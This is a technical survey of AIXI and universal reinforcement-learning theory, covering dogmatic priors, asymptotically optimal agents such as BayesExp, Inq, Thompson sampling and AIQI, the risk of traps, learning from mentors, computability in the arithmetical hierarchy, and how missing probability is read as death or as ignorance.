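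A dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's Legg–Hutter intelligence close to the lowest possible score. Suppose a fixed mixture ξ is used to measure intelligence. Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any such policy has a positive estimated value after every history. Discounting makes rewards beyond some finite time negligible, so only finitely many histories matter, and ε can be set below the policy's smallest value on them. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy and ε then copies the policy on all of those histories, so its score is also close to the minimum.

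Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, has a score close to the highest possible under some universal mixture. A high score, and therefore balanced Pareto optimality, is meaningful only relative to a specified universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's remaining optimality properties are all either trivial or subjective, and that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

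### Can a better machine or more training solve the problem?

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose such a machine, but "natural" is hard to define. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely. He looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists.

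Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from some reference machine, but the reference machine must still be chosen. The test is also weak, because the dogmatic machine for a simple policy passes it. The translation program in one direction takes 7 bits if ε is 0.01, and the one in the other direction takes little more than the descriptions of the machine, the policy and ε.

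Several participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested using an ordinary programming language. The original poster shared the intuition that this would work but pointed out that it isn't a proof. Simple arithmetic gives the intuition some support. If the program for an environment that punishes deviations from π is 10 bits longer than the program for the same environment without the punishment, the punishing version has about a thousandth of the other's weight. If these two were the only candidates, AIXI would deviate from π whenever it expected to gain more than 0.1 per cent by doing so. The dogmatic prior works only because it makes the more complicated environment the more probable one.

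As one participant objected, for any programming language there is some mixture of environments in which AIXI does very badly. That mixture consists almost entirely of an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Such an environment exists for any deterministic agent, so the objection is not an argument against a particular language. Orseau's theorem is a more serious obstacle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal to the choice of prior. The prior does explain failures in bandits and other simple environments, but even with a sensible prior, AIXI can still fail because of the good enough effect.

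Another proposal in the discussion was a long initial training phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many different actions. This works immediately against the simplest dogmatic prior. The environment ρ assigns probability 0 to any reward after a deviation, so a single forced deviation that brings a reward rules out ρ. Leike's analysis of the self-optimizing theorem also supports the idea in principle, because a Bayesian agent that observes a sufficiently exploratory history learns to act optimally from there.

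It is hard to know when to end the training phase. If a variant of ρ punishes only deviations after the millionth step, no shorter training phase can rule it out. Leike considers an agent that explores until its policy is close enough to optimal and then exploits, but rejects this strategy because checking whether the policy is close enough would require knowing the true environment. A participant in the discussion gave a more drastic example of a hypothesis that no acceptable training phase could refute. In this example, the prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun.

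A more radical reply is that AIXI is doing nothing wrong. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) extends his earlier proof, but states in its abstract that AIXI's behaviour "is still the most rational one". AIXI stops exploring because, given its beliefs and observations, exploring further has a lower expected reward than stopping. An agent that kept exploring would do better in ν but worse in μ, and the loss outweighs the gain under AIXI's weights.

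The LessWrong discussion contains an argument for the same view. Suppose two physical theories fit all observations so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish between them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. An agent should decide whether to run the experiment based on how probable the first theory is. An agent guaranteed to find the truth whatever its prior would eventually have to run this experiment and every other one that might kill it. On this view, the remedy is a better prior, and forced exploration is a mistake.

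Leike and Hutter have doubts about asymptotic optimality. The weak version allows an agent to walk into a trap, as in the heaven-and-hell example, and requires exploration that the agent itself expects to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. Lattimore and Hutter add that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour than behaviour in the limit.

But Bayes-optimality alone can't settle the question, because the agent that pulls the worse lever forever is also Bayes-optimal. It is rational given its beliefs, and its prior meets every formal condition in the theory of AIXI. To call its behaviour a mistake, one needs either a reason to reject that prior or a standard that doesn't depend on the prior. Leike and Hutter offer neither, and end their paper by asking what a good optimality criterion for general agents would be.

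## Which agents are asymptotically optimal, and at what cost?

Several agents explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. Most of them keep AIXI's mixture and update it by Bayes' rule, but add a rule for when to explore. The agent has to keep exploring forever without losing much reward in the long run, which it can do by acting partly at random. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent exploring with probability 1/t at step t does so infinitely often, although the probability goes to zero.

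This simple rule can fail in general environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point to features that appear increasingly rarely. Suppose an action reveals something useful only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its infinite life, the agent explores at these steps 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time on average, so it may never discover what the action reveals. If the exploration probability falls more slowly, even rarer events cause the same problem.

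### Exploring for information

BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to learn something. They measure learning by how far the weights of the environments move. If w(ν) is the weight before some percepts and w′(ν) the weight after them, the information gain is

Σ w′(ν) · log₂(w′(ν)/w(ν)).

If two environments are equally probable and an action reveals which is the true one, the information gain is 1 bit. If both environments respond to the action identically, the gain is 0. A Bayesian agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, but it can calculate how much it expects them to move.

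An agent's expected total information gain over its whole life, computed under its own mixture, is at most the entropy of its prior, Σ w(ν) · log₂(1/w(ν)). With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy is 2 bits. An agent that starts a burst of exploration only when it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits therefore starts at most 200 bursts on average under the mixture, and at most 200/w(μ) on average in the true environment μ. The argument requires a prior with finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use weights that fall slightly faster than AIXI's 2^(−K(ν)).

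BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, compares the expected information gain with a threshold that slowly falls to zero. If the gain exceeds the threshold, the agent ignores reward and maximises information gain for a burst of steps. Otherwise, it acts as AIXI would. The length of a burst depends on the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry all but a small share of the remaining discount weight.

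Outside its bursts of exploration, BayesExp would learn little from any course of action, so its predictions are nearly right even for those it doesn't take, whereas AIXI's are reliable only for its own actions. BayesExp can still lose a lot of reward during a burst, but bursts become rare, so it is weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that this result requires a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise a single burst could take up a fixed share of the agent's life.

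Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, never commits itself to a burst. For every length m, it works out the m-step "expedition" with the highest expected information gain G. At each step, it follows this expedition with probability

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G},

where η is a constant, and it does the same for the m-step expeditions it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. With the remaining probability, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. To complete an expedition, Inq must therefore choose it m times in a row. For three steps, the chance is at most (1/36)³, or one in 46,656. This is slow, but an agent that bound itself to long expeditions would see its value drop each time it set out.

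Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Nobody had known before whether any policy could be. The proof relies on a limit on how much information Inq can gain. If Inq explored with more than some fixed probability infinitely often, it would gain infinite information, which the limit rules out. Its exploration probability therefore goes to zero, and so does the information available from any expedition of a given length. Its predictions then become accurate for every plan of that length, so it can pick a nearly optimal one.

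The theorem requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. An agent whose horizon keeps growing might need to predict accurately over longer and longer stretches before it has learned how. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in it, even one that randomizes its actions.

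### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for bandits. Leike and colleagues extend it to general environments as follows:

1. Draw an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

The share of discount weight that the horizon may leave out shrinks to zero over time. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, without further conditions on the discount.

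The weight of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it from time to time and learns how much reward the optimal policy for that environment earns. It also draws environments that predict more reward than is available. When it acts on such a prediction and the reward doesn't come, that environment loses weight. Eventually, almost every environment the agent draws has an optimal policy that is also close to optimal in the true environment.

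Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent sticks to a plan after it has begun to go wrong. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, action β always earns 1/2, while α leads into a side path without reward. The agent keeps sampling environments in which playing α twice has recently begun to pay off. With γ = 0.9, turning back after the first α is worth 0.45, but the agent plays α again, which is worth at most 0.405. The agent makes this mistake infinitely often with probability 1.

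In both papers, Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, citing Leike and colleagues, who prove only that it is optimal in mean and leave open whether it is weakly optimal.

Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward while it explores. Suppose one lever always gives 0.99, while one of a hundred others gives 1 and the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 stays with the safe lever, so over 100 steps it earns 1 unit less than the best lever would give. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50 units and then earns 0.01 more per step than the safe lever gives.

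The choice of prior can reduce this loss. AIXI's class contains the mixture ξ, so one can give ξ a weight close to 1. This weight never changes, because ξ then assigns the same probabilities as the whole mixture. The agent draws ξ nearly every time and acts as AIXI, so its Legg–Hutter intelligence is nearly maximal. It explores in the remaining draws.

### Predicting returns instead of percepts

AIXI and the agents above all predict percepts and then plan. AIQI, or Universal AI with Q-Induction, does neither. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee describe an agent that predicts only how much reward will follow each action. The quantity it predicts is the return over the next H steps,

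(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · rₜ₊H₋₁),

rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. A Bayesian mixture of return-predictors gives a probability for each possible rounded return, given the history and the action. AIQI averages these returns for each available action. It takes the action with the highest average with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action at random.

The agent learns the return of a step only H − 1 steps later. AIQI therefore inserts past returns into its history only every N steps, with N at least H, and keeps N separate mixtures, which it uses in turn. With H = 3 and N = 5, for example, the mixture it uses at step 20 has learned from the returns of steps 5, 10 and 15, all known by then.

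The main theorem is that for any ε > 0, some choice of parameters makes AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best available value is at most ε in the limit. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to explore in one step out of a thousand (τ = 0.001), round returns to multiples of 0.001, and set H = 66 and N = 104.

The proof begins with the one-step gap, which is what the agent could gain by taking the best action now and then continuing with its own policy. This gap becomes small as the predictions improve. The full gap is at most the one-step gap plus γ times the expected full gap at the next step. If every one-step gap is at most 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the full gap is therefore at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

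This argument requires accurate predictions even after action sequences that the agent rarely plays. Constant random exploration guarantees that every sequence of a given length keeps coming up, but possibly very rarely. With two actions and the parameters above, the proof requires the mixtures to come within about 10⁻¹²⁹ of the true distribution, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long AIQI needs to learn. Because AIQI never stops exploring, its guarantee allows a permanent loss of up to ε.

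The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This condition is circular because that distribution depends on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixtures. One known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can use the same device.

Kim and Lee also prove that any strongly ε-optimal policy comes within ε of AIXI's value in the mixture ξ, measured from the histories that policy reaches. AIQI is therefore asymptotically Bayes-optimal to within ε as well.

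The same method applies to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns a model of the environment and a model of its own policy. It estimates the value of each action, assuming it will then behave as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Kim and Lee consider some assumptions in the original optimality proof unjustified. They add random exploration at a constant rate and prove asymptotic ε-optimality without those assumptions, provided that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers.

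AIQI lacks one property that AIXI has. Suppose an agent learns from a history that some other policy produced. If any policy can learn to act optimally from such histories, AIXI can too, by Hutter's self-optimizing theorem. Kim and Lee construct a case where AIQI can't. In the simplest version, with γ = 0.5, steps come in pairs, and the reward arrives at the end of each pair:

- Playing action 1 twice brings 1.
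- Playing action 1 and then something else brings 0.
- Starting with any other action brings 0.27.

The policy that produced the history seldom repeats action 1, so starting with action 1 brought only 0.13 on average. AIQI learns these averages, so it avoids action 1. AIXI learns how the environment works and can infer that playing action 1 twice is best. At the start of each pair, AIQI's value is at least 0.15 below the optimum, no matter how long the history is.

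| Agent | Asymptotic guarantee | Environments | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | weakly optimal | all computable | horizon grows more slowly than age; finite-entropy prior |
| Thompson sampling | optimal in mean | any countable class, such as all computable ones | true environment in the class |
| Inq | strongly optimal | all computable | bounded horizon; finite-entropy prior |
| AIQI | strongly optimal to within ε | those for which its predictors have a grain of truth | geometric or faster discounting; constant exploration |
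| Self-AIXI with random exploration | strongly optimal to within ε | any countable class | its own policy among those it models; geometric discounting; constant exploration |

### Why these agents end up trying everything

An agent that destroys itself at the first step satisfies all these guarantees, as in the heaven-and-hell example, because they depend only on the reward it can still get. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality is also a reason agents fall into traps.

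Assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. Suppose that a robot with a strongly optimal policy comes to the edge of a cliff infinitely often but steps forward only five times in its life. Now imagine an identical environment, except that a sixth step forward brings a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable if the real one is. The robot never takes the sixth step, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and acts the same way. In the imagined environment, it passes up a value of 1 each time it stands at the edge after its fifth step, while its own value stays clearly below 1 because the real environment has no heaven. This contradicts strong optimality, so the robot must step forward infinitely often.

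By induction, the argument extends to plans of any length. A strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often from every situation that keeps recurring and a program can recognise. If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

The agent can survive only if such opportunities stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove that, with probability 1, a strongly optimal agent is either destroyed or incapacitated. For weakly optimal agents, the result covers only opportunities that recur in a positive share of all steps.

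BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if there is a heaven. The paper that shows this predates AIQI, but the same conclusion follows directly from AIQI's constant random exploration, which gives every plan of a given length a fixed minimum probability.

AIXI may avoid this outcome because of the good enough effect. In an example by Cohen and colleagues with γ = 0.9, an agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to an action never working and spreads the other half over the steps at which it might start to work. Trying the action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, but after a failed attempt at step 100, trying again has a value of at most 0.46. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for the agent to stop trying at that point.

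The theorem doesn't specify when destruction happens, and it covers only agents that must do well in every computable environment. An agent that knows from the start that there is no reward below the cliff doesn't need to jump. The argument therefore supports giving agents prior knowledge or asking for a weaker guarantee.

### When mistakes are recoverable

In environments without irreversible mistakes, asymptotic optimality implies good performance over the agent's whole life. The usual measure is regret, the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy over the first m steps minus that of the agent. If regret grows sublinearly in m, the average loss per step goes to zero. The heaven-and-hell example shows that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in general.

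Leike and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. In a recoverable environment, if one agent follows the optimal policy from the start and another behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to it, the difference between their expected values from step t goes to zero as t grows. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under these conditions.

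Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount. Suppose a mistake takes ten steps to undo. With γ = 0.9, those steps always carry 65 per cent of the remaining weight, so the relative loss from a mistake never shrinks. If step k instead has weight e^(−√k)/√k, they carry about 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000. A partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, is recoverable if the horizon grows but may not be under geometric discounting. This limits what the theorem adds for Inq and AIQI, whose proofs need a bounded horizon.

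The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls a lever worth 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a lever worth 1 at all other steps, loses only 20 units of reward in a million steps. But with geometric discounting, its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum whenever it pulls the first lever, so it isn't optimal in mean.

### Learning from a mentor or from demonstrations

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which has a weaker guarantee and leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or another program, and need not be an expert. The more Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. When Mentee chooses for itself, it maximises expected reward. If the horizon is bounded and Mentee's prior has finite entropy and includes the mentor's policy, the probability of deferring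 to the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it asked for help in about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee could ask the mentor for help. The paper acknowledges that Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own predictions.

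*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) removes reward from the agent's definition. The agent uses a universal mixture of programs that generate both actions and observations. It updates the programs' weights only on observations, because its own actions are not evidence about the world. It chooses each action by sampling from the mixture's prediction of the next action.

The standard of success is the action that the world would have produced in the agent's place. At each point where an action is due, a coin flip decides whether the world shows this action or the agent has to supply it. The agent doesn't know the result when it forms its prediction, so what it learns from the actions it sees also applies to those it must supply. If μ is the computable measure that describes the world, the total expected divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the correct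 ones is at most

r · ln(1/w(μ)),

where r is the highest odds that the agent has to act. With w(μ) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a fair coin, r is 1 and the bound is about 69. If the agent has to supply nine actions out of ten, r is 9 and the bound rises to about 624. When there is only one correct action each time, the expected number of wrong actions is also below this bound.

None of the asymptotic guarantees for reward-maximising agents includes this finite bound on mistakes. Ortega obtains it by turning action into prediction, which requires the agent to keep receiving demonstrations of the right behaviour. If the demonstrations are bad, the agent learns to copy them. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, and in an environment with traps, a single mistake can destroy the agent.

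## How far is AIXI from being computable?

Whether a program can compute AIXI's actions is a separate question from which environments AIXI can learn. The true measures in AIXI's class are all computable, but that doesn't make its policy computable. Even when it plays noughts and crosses, AIXI weighs every program that fits the history, and no general test shows which of the slow ones will ever produce output. The term "limit-computable" can be confusing because it applies to both questions. AIXI's class leaves out some limit-computable environments, but limit-computable policies can come as close to AIXI's value as we like.

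### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. Here are four questions about a program p:

| Level | Question about p | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | Is there a k such that p halts within k steps? | p halts |
| Π₁ | Is p still running after k steps, for all k? | p never halts |
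| Σ₂ | Is there an i such that, for all k, p prints fewer than i symbols in k steps? | p prints finitely many symbols |
| Π₂ | For all i, is there a k such that p prints at least i symbols in k steps? | p prints forever |

Σ questions (the Σ here is not a sum) begin with "there is", Π questions begin with "for all", and the subscript counts the alternating blocks of these quantifiers. A question belongs to Δₙ if it has both a Σₙ and a Πₙ form. Δ₁ contains exactly the questions that a program can answer, because "yes" and "no" each amount to the existence of some number, and a program can run both searches at once until one succeeds. Each higher level requires a stronger halting oracle.

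Leike and Hutter place a function f in the hierarchy by asking whether f(x) is greater than a given fraction q. If f is lower semicomputable, this is a Σ₁ question, because the answer is yes exactly when there is a k such that the k-th lower bound exceeds q. Computable functions belong to Δ₁ and limit-computable ones to Δ₂.

An ordinary program can make guesses that always settle on the right answer only if the question is in Δ₂. If its guesses do always settle correctly, the answer is yes exactly when there is a step m after which every guess is yes, and likewise for no. Both answers therefore have the Σ₂ form, which puts the question in Δ₂. Whether p prints forever is a question outside Δ₂, so no program's guesses always settle on the right answer. A program could guess "yes" whenever p prints a symbol and "no" whenever p has printed nothing for a while, but if p keeps printing after ever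 longer pauses, the guess will keep changing forever.

Leike and Hutter therefore require an ideal agent to be limit-computable, because otherwise it couldn't guide practical research.

### Why no version of AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. This leads to a contradiction:

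1. Another program could use it to simulate AIXI. That program could serve as an environment μ that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation.
2. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so in μ it gets 0 at every step. By on-policy value convergence, its estimate of its own future reward goes to zero.
3. The environment μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below the initial w(μ). Deviating would earn 1 forever in μ, so AIXI values a deviation at w(μ) or more. AIXI's own plan has the highest estimate of all, so that estimate can't fall below w(μ) either.

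The weight w(μ) may be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but it is a fixed positive number, and an estimate that goes to zero must eventually fall below it.

For a fixed, finite lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table, so some program contains it. The theorem rules out a single program that produces the right table for every lifetime.

The argument also doesn't rule out a computable policy that falls short of the optimum by more than w(μ). To find out how far AIXI is from being computable, Leike and Hutter examine exact and approximate versions separately. Their main results from 2015 are upper bounds, which means that a policy of the stated kind exists at the stated level:

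| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, a computable measure | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
| AIXI with the recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit-computable) |
| AIXI with the iterative value and a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit-computable) |
| AIXI with the iterative value and an endless, discounted future | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

Only Δ levels appear because an agent has finitely many actions. Confirming that it takes one action rules out the others, so a policy in Σₙ or Πₙ is also in Δₙ.

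The first row shows how hard planning is when the agent already knows its environment. With γ = 0.9, the next 66 steps carry all but a thousandth of the remaining discount weight, so the agent can choose a nearly optimal action by a finite calculation. If the agent doesn't know its environment, the level of a nearly optimal policy rises from Δ₁ to Δ₂. Requiring an exactly optimal policy adds a level in every row, and so does using the iterative value when the future is endless.

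### Ties between actions

An exactly optimal agent has to compare the values of its actions. If two values differ, good enough estimates eventually show which is larger, but they may never show that two values are equal.

For example, let actions α and β both have the true value 0.5. A program first estimates α at 0.49, then β at 0.495, then α at 0.499, then β at 0.4995, and so on. The action with the higher estimate changes with every update, so a program that always picks that action never settles on one. Either action would be right, but the program can't determine that the values are equal.

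Leike and Hutter show how hard this can get with an environment based on Π₂ questions. In one version, the environment shows the agent a randomly chosen program p. If the agent plays β, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it plays α, the environment draws a number i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, waits until p has printed i symbols, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If p never prints i symbols, the agent receives no further percepts.

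If p stops after ten symbols, α has value 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.999) and β has value 1. If p prints forever, the two actions tie. An optimal agent that prefers α in ties therefore plays α if and only if p prints forever, and no limit-computable policy can do that for every p. The result depends on the tie-breaking rule, since an agent that prefers β in ties could always play β here.

Accepting a nearly optimal policy removes the difficulty. The agent can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than a fixed margin, say 0.001. Once all its estimates are accurate enough, it switches only to actions that really are better, so it switches only finitely many times. The action it settles on is at most 0.001 worse than the best. These losses can add up over later steps, but with γ = 0.9 they total at most 0.01, ten times the loss from one step.

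Leike and Hutter note that the permitted loss ε can shrink to zero over time, at any computable rate, without raising the policy's level. The agent's value then approaches AIXI's, so they consider the restriction to ε-optimal policies mild.

### Futures that end

The iterative value is the older definition, from Hutter's 2005 book. It differs from the recursive value used so far only when the environment is a semimeasure with missing probability, as AIXI's mixture ξ is. From the start of the agent's life, and leaving out the division by the total discount weight, the two definitions are

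recursive: Σₖ Σ γₖrₖ · ν(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ)

iterative: lim Σ (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), as m → ∞

where the sums without an index run over all sequences of percepts, and the actions are those of the policy. The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it. The iterative value multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the future continues to step m. As m grows without limit, a future that ends at any point contributes nothing, not even the rewards the agent received before the end.

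Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with two actions:

- Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends.
- Action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with rewards of 0.

With γ = 0.9, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight. The recursive value is 0.1 for α and 0.001 for β, so an agent that maximizes it plays α. The iterative value of β is also 0.001, but the iterative value of α is 0 because the only future that follows it ends. An agent that maximizes iterative value therefore plays β and gets a hundredth of the reward it would have got from α. The small reward can be any positive number, so this fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

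The older definition, the iterative value, is a natural extension of how a chess program searches to a fixed depth and evaluates the positions there. It does the same for random environments, then lets the depth grow. The one-line formula for AIXI also has this form, since it counts only programs that respond at every step up to m. With a finite lifetime, using this form affects what the agent prefers but not the level of its policy in the arithmetical hierarchy.

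With an endless future, the iterative value is also harder to compute. Looking further ahead can raise the estimate, because more rewards count, or lower it, because more futures turn out to end. Whether a program continues forever is a Π₂ question. Under the recursive value, looking further ahead can only add reward, if rewards are never negative. A program can therefore approximate the expected reward from below. It can do the same for the probability of the history, so the quotient of the two is limit-computable.

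The same problem arises in pure prediction. Programs that print only finitely many symbols cause most of the trouble with semimeasures, so one could remove them from Solomonoff's prior M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) proves that for some universal machines the resulting mixture is no longer limit-computable. M's predictions are easier to approximate because M keeps these programs.

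### A limit-computable agent

A version of AIXI that plans over an infinite horizon is limit computable if it uses the recursive value function and only has to come within ε of the optimal value. This holds for every universal machine.

It can't be made computable for every machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like ξ until the observations encode some program p. After that, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if p halts, and otherwise no further percept. They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment four times the weight of ξ, so the two have 0.8 and 0.2 of the total:

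- If p halts, β has a value of at least 0.8, and α has at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6.
- If p doesn't halt, α has a value of at least 0.4, and β has at most 0.2.

The difference is at least 0.2 either way. An agent that always stays within 1/9 of the optimum therefore plays β if and only if p halts, which no program can determine for every p. With the iterative value, a similar construction uses Π₂ questions, so even a nearly optimal agent isn't limit-computable on such a machine.

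The abstracts of both papers state without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable. The theorems prove this for the iterative value with an infinite horizon and certain universal machines. For exact AIXI with the recursive value, they prove only that it is not computable and that it is in Δ₃. The gap between these two results comes from ties between AIXI's best actions. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a finite table could store the action to take after each, and exact AIXI would be limit-computable as well. For the iterative version, Leike and Hutter leave open whether some universal machine limits ties to finitely many histories or produces them after infinitely many.

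AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, but BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough, is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the horizon grows slowly enough. BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, which puts it in Δ₃. Replacing these with nearly optimal ones makes the agent limit-computable (Δ₂) and keeps it weakly asymptotically optimal. No deterministic policy can do this at a lower level, because the next level down for policies is Δ₁ (computable), and no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all these environments.

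Limit-computability is still far from a working program, because a real agent has to act without knowing whether its choice is final. AIXItl takes a different approach and sets a fixed limit on computing time.

### Missing probability as death

What it means for a future to end matters if the agent's value depends on how we treat such futures. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

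Missing probability counts as a reward of 0 forever, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are positive but seeks it if all rewards are negative. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They add that such an agent would be dangerous.

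Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step goes to zero along the path it takes, whatever the real risk. For example, suppose its environment ends with probability 0.1 at each step, and compare this environment with an otherwise identical one that never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one by 0.9, so after 44 steps the ratio is about a hundredth of what it was. Only the agent's death would favour the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

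This doesn't extend to actions AIXI avoids. If stepping off a cliff is certain death and everything else is safe, surviving on safe ground gives AIXI no evidence about the cliff, so it can keep expecting a step off it to be fatal.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter question this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a forum post about the paper, Wyeth writes that he doesn't think the death interpretation "has been sufficiently justified".

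A program that stops printing may have only stopped making predictions, while the world goes on. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the missing probability as total ignorance. The agent considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. These distributions differ in how they spread the missing probability over possible continuations. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across these distributions is highest.

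If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the result equals the recursive value. In other cases, the two interpretations can lead to different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the environment has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

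| Policy | Value if the ending is death | Worst-case value if it is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always play action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always play action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Under the death interpretation, an agent that always plays action 2 has only a 1/4 probability of earning the second step's reward, for example. Under the ignorance interpretation, rewards continue after the predictions stop, and the lowest possible reward in this environment is 1, so action 2 never does worse than action 1 and the agent prefers it.

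Adding a constant to all rewards shifts every worst-case value equally, so on this view an agent with negative rewards has no reason to seek an ending. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest that a well-founded way of redistributing the missing probability might be better, though they know of no standard method that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable.

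The ignorance interpretation improves the computability of the value function. As a program computes more of the semimeasure's probability, definite predictions replace worst-case assumptions, which can only raise the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the optimal value is lower semicomputable for a broad class of goals, including many that are not sums of rewards. Under the death interpretation, this fails in general when rewards can be negative, because a newly computed future may be worth less than the 0 assigned to death.

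The agent's policy doesn't move to a lower level as a result. Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal agent needs only limit-computable values, but it still has to compare two of them to choose an action. If the lower bounds are 0.3 for one action and 0.2 for another, the agent can't tell which is better, because either bound may still rise.

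## What if the environment contains agents as powerful as AIXI?

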